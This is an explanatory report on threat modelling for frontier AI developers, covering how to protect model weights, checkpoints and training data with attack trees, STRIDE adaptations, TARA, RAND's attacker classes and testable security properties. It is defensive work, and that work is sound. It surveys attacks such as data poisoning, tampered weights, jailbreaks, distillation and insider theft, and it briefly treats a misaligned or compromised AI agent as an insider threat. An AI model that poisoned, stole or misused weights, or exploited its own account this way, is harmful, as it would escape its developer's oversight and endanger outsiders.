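# Threat modelling and risk scoring for the training and weight security of frontier AI

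## What is protected and how a threat analysis proceeds

Threat modelling is the security work that comes before any defence. The people who build or run a system write down what in it is worth protecting, who might attack it and how, and then decide which attacks to spend money defending against first. Engineers developed the practice for ordinary software and military equipment. A developer of frontier AI, meaning models that match or exceed the capability of the best in existence, faces the same task, but its property is unusual because much of the company's value is in files that a thief can copy.

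Those files hold the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The US research organisation RAND (2024) built its study of AI security around the weights because they combine everything expensive about a model: the data, the computing and the accumulated improvements in method. The study cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. It cites a cost of less than half a cent for generating a thousand tokens (word fragments, equivalent to about 750 words) with a finished model. At those prices, the cost of training GPT-4 once would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the developer fixed before training,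 but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights. A leak cannot be reversed, and by 2024 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

A threat model is the written result of a threat analysis. It records what needs protection, from whom, against which attacks, and under which assumptions. For an AI developer, the first item to protect is the weights of its AI models. The developer can identify the other items by following a model through its life cycle.

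### From raw data to users

A hypothetical developer trains one large language model and sells access to it. Its staff first collect data by copying text from the public web and buying more from commercial suppliers. They discard useless or duplicated text and store the rest. In pre-training, thousands of chips process this data for weeks or months, and after each batch the training code adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. The code periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point, often with the extra data needed to resume training.

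Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, such as sample answers from experts, human ratings of the model's own answers, or tasks that a program can mark. Employees, and sometimes outside testers, then evaluate what the model can do and whether it would be safe to release. Finally, the developer copies the weights to its serving infrastructure, the machines and software that run a trained model and answer users' requests.

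| Stage | What an attacker could steal | What an attacker could alter | What an attacker could disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Purchased or private datasets; filtering methods | Documents in the training set, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants (poisoning) | Data stores; suppliers' feeds |
| Pre-training | Checkpoints; training code and settings | Training code, settings or a checkpoint | The computing cluster; the checkpoints from which a crashed run would resume |
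| Fine-tuning | Expert answers and ratings; the nearly finished weights | Ratings, or the program that marks the tasks | The tools with which people rate answers |
| Evaluation | Secret test questions; unpublished results | Test scores; the copy of the model under test | Test systems, which delays the release |
| Serving | The weights; users' conversations; the model's abilities, by training another model on its outputs (distillation) | The weights or instructions that the servers load | The service itself |

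*AI Product Security*, a 2023 primer for developers, adds that an attacker can strike wherever a model passes from one state to the next. It also mentions pipelines that use feedback to support retraining. When users supply that feedback, ordinary customers gain some influence over the training data, though they otherwise interact only with the last stage. A few malicious values may do no damage if the feedback comes from many sources.

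An attacker can alter a model as well as steal it, and can tamper with each of its parts. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), which proposes a scheme for checking model files, lists silent edits to the weights, changes to the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), data hidden in the bits of the weights, and the insertion of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) names annotation tools, machine-learning frameworks and container images, which package software ready to run. A model file can also carry a program. *AIBoMGen* (2026) gives the example of a file for Keras, a common machine-learning library, in which an attacker has placed a layer that can run arbitrary code when someone loads the model.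 These papers list possible attacks, and a listing is not evidence that anyone has used the attack against a frontier developer.

The table starts with the developer's assets, not with known attacks. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) recommends this order because defenders can then analyse their product once and reuse the analysis for many attacks.

### Three ways to lose a checkpoint

Security engineers sort harm by the property it destroys: confidentiality, integrity or availability. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training can illustrate all three. If a contractor copies it to a private drive, confidentiality is lost because someone without authority now has the information, even though the original is still in place, the run continues and perhaps nobody notices. If an intruder edits the checkpoint, integrity is lost because its contents are no longer what the developer's training produced.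 If the intruder deletes the checkpoint and its backups, availability is lost, and the next hardware fault sends the run back to an earlier state or to the beginning.

Protecting one property can weaken another. A backup in a second data centre makes deletion less serious but gives a thief a second place to steal from, so a developer has to decide which property would be worst to lose for each asset. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights and left out integrity and availability. A developer that relied on it alone would have no guidance on poisoned data or deleted checkpoints.

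### From a threat to a risk

Most of the remaining terms come from general information security. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a threat in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* as any circumstance or event that could harm organisations, individuals or the nation through an information system. The definition covers attacks, malicious administrators, honest mistakes and power cuts, but threat modelling for weight security deals mainly with deliberate threats. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, whether in software or elsewhere, such as a rule that lets engineers approve their own access requests.

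An attack vector is one way of gaining access or causing harm, such as using a stolen password. A password alone rarely gets an attacker to the weights, because they still have to log in, find the storage system, obtain the right to read it and move what may be terabytes of data out. An attack path is the whole sequence of attack vectors from the attacker's starting point to the asset. NIST uses a near equivalent, the "threat scenario". It prefers sequences to lists of single weaknesses because some vulnerabilities become exposed only after an attacker has exploited others.

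An attack tree collects the paths to one goal in a single diagram. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, put the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches below. Branches under an OR node are alternatives; branches under an AND node are steps that the attacker must all complete. In the simplest version the analyst marks each step possible or impossible. An OR node is then possible if any of its branches is, an AND node only if all of them are. The analyst can also give each step a cost to the attacker, and the costs travel up the tree by two rules:

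- cost of an OR node = min(c₁, …, cₙ)
- cost of an AND node = c₁ + … + cₙ

A very small tree for the invented developer might look like this, with purely illustrative prices:

- Goal: obtain a copy of the weights (OR)
  - Bribe an engineer who has access to them: $400,000
  - Break in from outside (AND)
    - Steal a password: $10,000
    - Get past the second login check: $50,000
    - Move the files out unnoticed: $120,000

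The break-in costs $180,000 in all, less than the $400,000 bribe, so the goal costs $180,000. Suppose the developer now restricts outgoing traffic so tightly that moving the files out costs $500,000. The cost of the break-in rises to $560,000, but the cost of the goal rises only to $400,000, because a sensible attacker switches to the bribe. Schneier shows the same effect with a safe. Paying the person who knows the combination more raises the cost of the bribe from $20,000 to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, the cost of the next cheapest attack. NIST calls an attacker's switch in response to a defence threat shifting. Because of it, a developer who judges each path by itself will overrate many defences.

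Which branches of an attack tree matter depends on the attacker. In Schneier's example, a bored graduate student usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail, but organised crime will. A tree also includes only the attacks its makers thought of. Schneier advises them to ask someone else to add to it, possibly over several months, and concedes that they may still have forgotten an attack.

To decide whether an attack path justifies spending money, the developer needs two estimates, the first of which is likelihood. NIST defines this as the chance that someone starts the attack within a stated period, combined with the chance that the attack then does harm. Assessors can consult records for floods or hardware faults, but they typically judge the likelihood of deliberate attacks from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. The one or two known leaks that RAND cites suggest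 that weight theft has left almost no records, so its likelihood is a judgement rather than a measured frequency.

Impact is the magnitude of the harm an attack would cause. NIST includes harm to outsiders, which matters here because a thief may use a stolen model to attack people who have no connection with the developer. A company that counted only its own losses would rate the theft too low. Risk is a function of likelihood and impact, but NIST prescribes no formula for combining them. Analysts who want to rank attacks choose a formula and calculate a risk score, which is a number for comparing attacks and not a probability.

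### Four questions

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces the whole exercise to four questions, whose wording he worked out between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack asks people not to rephrase the four questions. Asking "What are we building?" instead of "What are we working on?" would invite a team to analyse the entire product, including finished parts that are expensive to change. For an AI developer, "working on" directs attention to next month's training run rather than a model already on sale. "What can go wrong?" lets the team avoid arguing about what counts as a threat. In answer to the question about what to do, a team may fix a problem, accept the risk, transfer it to someone else or drop the feature that creates it. "Did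 we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find some threats) and now covers whether the work was effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* asks instead about a "good enough" job. Shostack sees how this wording is useful for beginners but finds it hard to say what would be good enough.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Condensed Process* turns the questions into tasks for teams that have days rather than weeks. Teams draw how data flows through the system, mark the components whose failure would be fatal, brainstorm attacks on those components, put the listed mitigations in place, and repeat the process periodically. This is too thin for a frontier developer for two reasons. "What are we working on?" is harder to answer when nobody has fully specified how the system behaves. The process also has no step for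 ranking attacks, which a developer needs when it can't afford to address every candidate attack.

### TARA

*Threat Assessment & Remediation Analysis (TARA)*, written by Wynn, Whitmore and colleagues (2011) for MITRE, a US non-profit research corporation, sets out a method of the same name for ranking attacks and choosing countermeasures. Assessors first decide which assets, what range of attacks and which types of attacker to cover. They then take candidate attacks from a catalogue and eliminate those whose preconditions are not met, such as an attack on a SQL database where there is no such database. They score the remaining attacks with a single scoring model and enter them in a threat matrix, a table that ranks the attacks by risk score and shows which assets and attacker types each one concerns. From the matrix they pick the attacks to act on and look for countermeasures that would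 prevent, limit or detect them, or help with recovery. They weigh the usefulness of each countermeasure against its cost and recommend the cheapest combination that gives adequate protection.

These steps cover Shostack's first three questions. None of them checks the result, so the developer has to add the fourth.

The US defence department sponsored the work, and MITRE intended it for military systems in procurement or already in service. The 2011 worked example covers a network switch and an internet telephony gateway. Wynn (2014), in *Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA)*, reports over a dozen assessments for Air Force, Navy and Army programmes since 2011, and MITRE (2020) was still teaching the method in a workshop. A brief search of research papers and the web found no published application to AI training. Applying it to AI training, as this report does below, extends the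 method to a use with no record of success or failure.

One argument for the extension is that Wynn assumes a capable, state-sponsored attacker will get through the outer defences, and counts the security features themselves among the things such an attacker can exploit. That suits a developer whose weights may interest governments. An argument against it is that someone has to write much of the catalogue afresh for AI training. Wynn and colleagues give sample entries on matters such as phishing, database injection and tampered firmware, and warn that an assessment based on stale catalogue data could do more harm than good.

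Other procedures share the acronym. At Intel, TARA stands for "threat agent risk assessment", a method that narrows an immense number of possible attacks to the most likely exposures, according to Intel's *Prioritizing Information Security Risks with Threat Agent Risk Assessment* (2010). Intel's *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (2015) recounts that the company at first left out attackers' motives because it believed they made no difference to defence, then reversed that decision after applying the method. In ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, TARA stands for "threat analysis and risk assessment". From here on, TARA means MITRE's method.

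Wynn and colleagues state that an assessment cannot produce a good result without system documentation and the cooperation of management and the contractors who build the system. The developer of a language model can provide its code and network plans, but no document that describes how the model should behave in the way that design documents for a network switch state what the switch should do.

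## Describing a system that has no fixed specification

Without a specification of how the model should behave, a security analyst can't easily tell normal operation from an attack. The developer can still write exact specifications for its storage and networks.

All numbers for the hypothetical developer are illustrative. Its model has one trillion parameters, or weights. The training code writes checkpoints to an object store, a storage system for very large amounts of data, and 40 researchers can read them. Customers' programs send requests through an API, a fixed interface between pieces of software. The model runs on servers in the developer's data centre and on rented servers at a partner cloud company.

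### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

A conventional analysis starts with a data-flow diagram. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, the diagram needs only enough detail to show the system's security properties and where it is open to attack. It has four kinds of element: external entities (such as customers), processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. Each flow is labelled with the type of data and the transfer protocol.

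A diagram of the example developer's serving path would have four boxes: a customer, the gateway that receives requests, the server that runs the model, and the object store from which the server loads the weights. Three arrows would connect them if a request and its answer share an arrow.

The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, the lines between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft's examples include the line between the public internet and a private network, and the lines around virtual machines and containers. When a call crosses a boundary, the system often has to check who is calling and what the caller may do, and the receiving side may have to treat the data as untrusted. The example developer has one boundary between customers and the gateway, another between the researchers' laptops and the object store, and a third between its own network and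 the partner's.

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed in 1999, lists six types of threat, each of which violates one property that a system should have (*Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*).

| Threat | Property it violates | Case at the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An intruder logs in to the object store as one of the 40 researchers |
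| Tampering | Integrity | Someone edits a checkpoint |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiability: nobody can later deny an action | A researcher copies a checkpoint and deletes the log entry |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider reads the weights |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone floods the API with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An account with permission only to read checkpoints gains control over everyone's permissions |

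The analyst applies the six threat types to every element. Seven elements give 42 combinations, many of which the analyst can dismiss at once. *SecMLOps* (2026) describes such a session for a machine-learning system, in which a security engineer, a system architect and a data scientist filled in a matrix of elements and threats with the probability and potential impact of each.

To judge a combination, the analyst has to know what the element should do. This is easy for an object store. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) explains that object storage drops the usual files and folders and supports only two basic operations, storing an object and fetching it. A short table of accounts and permissions therefore covers most of what the store should and should not do.

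### What the diagram leaves out

The diagram shows the model as one more process, with text going in and text coming out. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) argues that analysts struggle to find the risks of language models with STRIDE because these models have only recently come into practical use. But some of the difficulty comes from how a model works, and more experience won't remove it.

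The model learns its behaviour in training, so the developer has no specification to compare that behaviour with. This limits what a check for tampering can detect. The developer can compute a checksum, a short number that changes if anyone edits a file, to confirm that its servers load exactly the file that training produced. But if an attacker planted documents in the training data, the poisoned model still passes, because nobody has changed the file since training.

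The model's uses are open-ended too. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that the capabilities, uses and risks of a general-purpose system are hard to identify in full, and that a more powerful model may have dangerous capabilities its developer would not have predicted from earlier versions. This makes the impact of theft uncertain, because when the training code saves a checkpoint, the developer may not yet know what a thief could do with it.

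A data-flow diagram also requires each flow to have a type. The model's output is text, but if another program runs that text, it becomes a command with that program's permissions. The input has the same problem because the model receives the developer's instructions and strangers' documents as one stream of text. Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* recommends explicitly separating instructions from data and setting narrow permissions for every tool the model can use. Guo and Tomlinson go further and count AI agents, models that act on their own through such tools, as data-centre insiders. On the example developer's diagram, a model that writes and runs code inside the training cluster would need its own account, as a contractor would.

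The training system also keeps changing. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and the software has to move work off faulty machines during a run. They also observe that traditional audits rely on snapshots, which suit such a system poorly. A diagram that names only the servers' functions will stay accurate longer than one that names individual servers, which may be wrong within a day.

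Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that part of the difficulty is one of principle. He builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. He extends it to guardrails, the filters and training that should keep a model from bad behaviour, and concludes that their robustness has limits. NIST (2026), where Vassilev works, presented the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating. A theorem of this kind can show that gaps exist, which is a reason to stop looking for a complete description of good behaviour. But it doesn't help a developer judge how much protection a given guardrail provides, because it gives no estimate of how many gaps there are or how much effort an attacker needs to find one.

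### What the developer can still specify

Vassilev's argument concerns what a model can be made to do. Most of the obstacles between a thief and the weights are ordinary computing, and the developer can describe them exactly:

- Storage: which store holds which checkpoints, and who may write, read or delete them.
- Networks: which machines may connect to each other, and how much data may leave.
- Identities: every person, program and AI agent with an account, and what each may do.
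- Permitted copies: how many copies of the weights exist, where they are, in what form, and who approved each one.

If a rule lets only 12 named accounts read the finished weights, the model's answers to strange questions do not affect whether that rule holds. There are two exceptions. The first is a model that holds an account itself, because its behaviour then determines how the account is used. The second is distillation, which does not require access to the stored files.

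The developer can specify its infrastructure, but existing standards may not have done so already. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys widely used security standards for assumptions that fail in AI data centres. These assumptions concern architecture, the points where a system enforces its rules, and what defenders can see.

### Versions of STRIDE for machine learning

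Several groups have tried to keep STRIDE and change what its terms cover. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is Microsoft's guidance for its own products. It tells teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and whoever supplied it, and to include the data stores in the analysis. Where an analyst would normally consult a specification, it provides questions for a review meeting about how the team would know if someone had poisoned the data, whether it could trace a bad record to the moment it entered the dataset, and whether it could return to an earlier model and retrain.

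They also pair each attack on a model with a familiar one, because security engineers and data scientists rarely share the same skills. Poisoning that targets particular outputs corresponds to an intruder installing a hidden program on a computer. Poisoning that spoils the whole dataset corresponds to denial of service by someone with a valid login. Reconstructing private training data from a model's answers corresponds to covert information disclosure. Many of their examples are classifiers, such as spam filters, and the advice on limiting confidence scores is less useful for a model that returns paragraphs of text.

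Marshall and colleagues present this as a change in how to view trust boundaries. Shostack, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, was puzzled by the claim. He read it as advice to consider where training data comes from and mark the boundary there, which any careful analyst would do anyway. He is right about the diagram, which needs no new symbol. But assuming that the data is already bad is still useful to a developer that trains on the public web, since nobody can read all the text before the run begins.

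*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) offers a fuller method, STRIDE-AI. The analyst lists assets in six categories: data, models, actors, processes, tools, and artefacts such as the model's architecture. For each asset, the analyst asks what it should do, what it must not do and how it could fail. These questions come from failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure that began in military engineering. The analyst then identifies the property that each failure violates and matches that property to one of STRIDE's six threats.

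For this to work, Mauri and Damiani had to redefine the properties for machine learning. A model is available, in their sense, only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise, so a server that responds promptly with nonsense counts as down. Their definition of confidentiality for training data is more exact. Let f be the training set, e any entry in it, and r a random entry. Replace e with r:

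f′ = f − {e} + {r}

The training set is confidential if, for every entry e, someone who observes a model trained on f can infer no more about e than someone who observes a model trained on f′. A nearest-neighbour model doesn't meet this definition because it contains the whole training set, which it searches for the closest example to each query. The definition limits what outsiders may learn without specifying what the model should answer. The example developer couldn't test this directly because each entry would require another full training run.

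Mauri and Damiani applied the method to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Devices at the plants sign their measurements, so an attacker can't insert fake measurements into the training data, and the analyst can delete that branch of the attack tree. But the company later adds the training labels on its own platform, where the signatures don't protect them, so an attacker there could flip the labels on genuine measurements. A frontier developer has the same problem if it verifies the text it buys but not the human ratings it later adds.

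The method's ready-made tables assign integrity and availability to "trained models", which leads the analyst to tampering and denial of service but not to theft. They assign confidentiality but not integrity to "model parameters". A checkpoint is both, and a developer that classified it as only one would overlook either theft or tampering, so the developer should check it against all six properties. Mauri and Damiani say that nobody can list all the failures of a machine-learning system at the first attempt.

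A newer framework, also called *STRIDE-AI* (2026), has a different design. It covers generative AI and has analysts mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the data-flow diagram, on the ground that traditional threat modelling looks for deterministic flaws. It classes the contamination of training data as tampering, and it classes jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions) as elevation of privilege. For weight security, the jailbreaking classification holds only if the model has tools that can reach files. Otherwise, a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot gains forbidden answers but no file access.

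These adaptations help an analyst notice more threats. The analyst still has to decide what would count as a failure, and four other kinds of description can replace the missing specification for that decision.

### Four substitutes for a specification

| Substitute | Input | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable losses and critical assets (Crown Jewels Analysis) | The organisation's objectives and what they depend on | A list of losses, and the assets behind each | Minor machines that lead to important ones; how the loss would come about |
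| Control structure and unsafe actions (STPA-Sec) | The losses; who gives which commands, and on what information | Commands that would lead to a loss in certain circumstances | Routes that bypass every command on the drawing |
| Functional zones | An inventory of machines and networks, with their functions | A map of zones and the crossings between them | In NIST's version: buildings, power and cooling, suppliers, staff |
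| Required properties | The losses, commands and crossings | Statements that someone can test | Losses that no statement covers; loose wording |

**Losses and critical assets.** Crown Jewels Analysis is MITRE's method for finding the assets an organisation can't do without. Analysts start from the organisation's objectives and trace which tasks, systems and finally machines each one depends on. Wynn and colleagues describe TARA as a possible next step, although a TARA assessment can also stand alone. The example developer sells access to a model that nobody else has. Its business depends on the weights, and keeping them secret depends on the encryption keys and on the identity system, the software that controls who can log in. The identity system is therefore a crown jewel, even though it contains no AI.

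Microsoft recommends asking early which actions an AI system should never take. It also warns that teams often neglect abstract assets such as users' trust or the correctness of answers. A search for critical machines would miss these assets, so the developer should list the losses it wants to prevent before it looks for the machines that could cause them.

**Control structures and unsafe actions.** STPA-Sec is the security version of STPA, a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, the commands each controller sends and the information it gets back. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when it is needed; gives it when it does harm; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or lets it last too long or stop too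 soon.

The command "grant read access to a checkpoint" can go wrong in several ways. A manager might grant access to someone who has moved to another team, withdraw it a month after an engineer resigns, or let a one-day permission run for a year. The analyst asks what could cause each case, such as an attacker falsifying the list of current staff or nobody updating it. STPA-Sec treats these two causes alike, which is useful because a thief can use an outdated permission as well as a forged one. The method doesn't require an analyst to know how the model behaves, but it covers only the controls that somebody has drawn in the diagram. Guo and Tomlinson mention that an accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs models, may still hold one user's data in memory when the next user's job starts. No command releases that data, so an analyst who studies only commands could miss it.

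**Functional zones.** Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones by function, a scheme they adapted from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers. The computing zone prepares data and trains and runs models. The data storage zone holds datasets, checkpoints and finished models. The access zone connects the data centre with the outside. Its AI gateway receives and routes customers' requests, and can filter them and limit their rate. Its data transfer nodes move large files in and out. The management zone handles accounts, job scheduling, monitoring and logs.

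Zones suit a changing system because a replacement server takes over the function of the old one. They also reduce a vague question about the whole site to a short list of crossings between zones to examine. The borders aren't always clear. Guo and Tomlinson note that a gateway may sit in the computing zone when AI agents use it. Most servers also contain a small management processor that runs beneath the operating system and connects to the management zone, so a single machine in the computing zone can belong to both.

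The scheme covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort, though they list insiders and suppliers among the threats. For a developer with 40 people who can read its checkpoints, personnel is a large omission. The scheme may also change. NIST released it as a first public draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. A brief search in early October found no final version.

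A **required property** is a statement that must stay true whatever the model does, such as "no complete copy of the weights leaves this zone". The developer can test it without predicting the model's answers. The property needs careful wording, because terms like "complete copy" are hard to define.

Guo and Tomlinson describe AI chips shifting from 64-bit and 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit ones. One trillion weights take 2 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. They take 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger, at 12 terabytes if the training code keeps three 32-bit numbers for every weight, as common methods do.

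An alarm that triggers when 2 terabytes leave the zone in one transfer would miss a thief who converts the weights to 8 bits or sends them out in a hundred pieces. A better definition of a complete copy is any set of files, at any precision and sent in any number of transfers, from which someone could rebuild a model of nearly the same ability. With a cap of 50 gigabytes a day on outgoing data, the 16-bit copy would take 40 days to send and the 4-bit copy 10, so the developer should base its limit on the smallest copy still worth stealing. This definition doesn't cover distillation, which needs a separate property.

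### The example developer's description

The developer's managers begin with the losses they can't accept:

- An outsider obtains the finished weights or a late checkpoint (theft).
- The model that customers use behaves as an attacker wants (corruption).
- An attacker destroys so many checkpoints that a training run has to start again (destruction).
- An outsider obtains customers' conversations or purchased training data (exposure).
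- A competitor reproduces most of the model's abilities from its answers (distillation).

The engineers leave out a service failure of a few hours, which they would regret but could tolerate. They then assign the machines to zones at both sites.

| Zone | Own data centre | Partner cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Training cluster; servers that answer customers | Rented servers that answer customers |
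| Data storage | Object store with training data, checkpoints and finished weights; conversation records | One encrypted copy of the finished weights |
| Access | Gateway for customers; login for researchers; data transfer nodes | Gateway for customers; connection that delivers new weights |
| Management | Identity system, encryption keys, job scheduler, logs | The partner's administration tools, which the developer can't inspect |

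They use the losses and the crossings between zones to write the required properties, and they give each property a test so that people can check whether the system meets it.

| Required property | Loss | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No complete copy of the weights leaves the data centre, except encrypted and to the partner cloud | Theft | Compare all outgoing data with the list of approved transfers |
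| Nobody can read a complete checkpoint without a second person's approval | Theft | Try it with an ordinary researcher's account |
| A register lists every copy of the weights, with its place, owner and expiry date | Theft | Search the storage at both sites for large files that are not in the register |
| No AI agent's account can read stored weights or change permissions | Theft, corruption | Try both actions from an agent's account |
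| Servers load only weights whose checksum two named people have approved | Corruption | Offer a server an altered file |
| Every training document has a record of its source | Corruption | Trace a random sample |
| No single account can delete a checkpoint and its backup | Destruction | Try it on a dummy checkpoint |
| Only named accounts can read conversations or purchased data, and each reading leaves a log entry | Exposure | Compare the log with the list of accounts |
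| No customer, counting linked accounts together, can exceed an agreed volume of answers without a review | Distillation | Send requests from several linked test accounts |

The last of the nine properties is the weakest, because someone has to choose the volume and heavy use by an honest customer can look much like distillation. The other eight concern files, accounts and machines, where tests give clear results.

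The second property already fails. Any of the 40 researchers can read a complete checkpoint alone, so an attacker who takes over one of their accounts can too. The developer found this gap by comparing the property with the permissions on its object store, without naming an attacker or an attack.

The developer can't run every test itself at the partner cloud. A partner administrator who can read a running server's memory might see the decrypted weights, and the developer can't see the tools that administrator uses. The developer can ask for a contractual right to inspect those tools. Until it has that right, it has to list the honesty and competence of the partner's administrators as an assumption in the threat model.

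## Choosing the attackers and collecting candidate attacks

The example developer wants no complete copy of its weights to leave its data centre without approval. A hobbyist and a foreign intelligence service might both try to take one, and defences that stop the hobbyist won't stop the intelligence service. So the developer has to decide which attackers it means to withstand before it collects candidate attacks.

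### Five classes of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) divides attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each category sets an upper limit on the people, time, money and access available for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; more experienced hackers who attack at random |
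| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure; no access to the developer | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure but no access; the insider has far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
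| OC4 | 100, including specialists in espionage and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

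The classes describe operations, so the same agency can mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. This is plausible given a press report, cited by RAND, that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Whether a developer faces an OC5 operation depends on how badly a state wants the developer's model, which can change as the model improves.

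The budgets understate a state's resources. An OC4 operation has $100,000 per person for a year, which would cover little more than salaries, so most of its infrastructure must already exist. RAND warns against the common habit of pricing an attack by what its tools would cost to buy. Its example is a $500,000 flaw in the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run code on the victim's computer. A state that already has such a flaw pays far less to use it again. An attack tree with one price on each branch can therefore be right for a criminal but badly wrong for a state, and the developer may need separate prices for each class of attacker.

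OC3 includes both a gang of ten and a single disgruntled researcher. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, but it acknowledges that the defences only partly overlap. A second login check may keep the gang out but won't stop a researcher who logs in with their own account. The example developer should therefore list the two separately.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the top class more fully. They wrote this preliminary draft for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. They keep RAND's figures of about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion, and add what such an attacker would be after:

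- the most capable models, above a threshold that the developer sets
- research and software that would help a rival build comparable models
- the data that goes into the models, which an attacker could poison
- the models' outputs, which an attacker could use for distillation

The draft is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that states would have strong reasons to acquire a model capable of such research, or to stop a rival from having one. The figures define an attacker to plan for, and nobody has measured an operation of this kind against an AI company.

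### Where the attacker starts

An attacker's resources are separate from its starting position. The example developer's engineers distinguish four starting positions and write down one theft and one act of sabotage for each.

| Position | Access at the start | Theft | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | None | Steals a researcher's login and copies a checkpoint | Uses a stolen administrator's account to delete checkpoints |
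| Insider | An account, a badge and knowledge of the defences | One of the 40 researchers copies a checkpoint | An engineer quietly changes the training code |
| Supplier | Whatever the developer buys from it or runs on its machines | An administrator at the partner cloud reads the weights from a server's memory | A data vendor delivers poisoned documents |
| Paying API user | The right to send requests and read the answers | Trains another model on the answers | Floods the service with expensive requests |

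Any class of attacker can take several of these positions. An amateur with a credit card can become a paying user. An intelligence service can bribe a researcher, get its own candidate hired or tamper with a supplier's product. A threat model that lists "insiders: OC3" covers an employee with a grudge but not one recruited by a state, who can draw on the state's money and tools. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk in many kinds of attack besides bribery. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned or compromised AI model as an insider.

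Some defences against theft don't work against sabotage. A daily cap on outgoing data can delay a thief by days, because the thief has to get the weights out, but it doesn't slow a saboteur, who can delete a checkpoint without sending anything out. The defender's costs also depend on which threats it plans for. Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. How many of those rules apply depends on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage, the theft of research ideas, and models that act on their own. A developer that adds sabotage to its threat model after the data centre is finished may have to rebuild part of it.

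### Two catalogues from RAND

The developer can draw candidate attacks from two RAND catalogues, which use the same nine categories. The first, published in 2024, contains 38 attack vectors for stealing weights. The second, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contains 44 for stealing algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper.

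| Category | Weights (2024) | Insights (2026) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Using a known flaw that the victim hasn't fixed |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | Obtaining a secret key on which the login system relies |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
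| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Wiretaps; reading signals that a machine gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Planting a device; an armed break-in |
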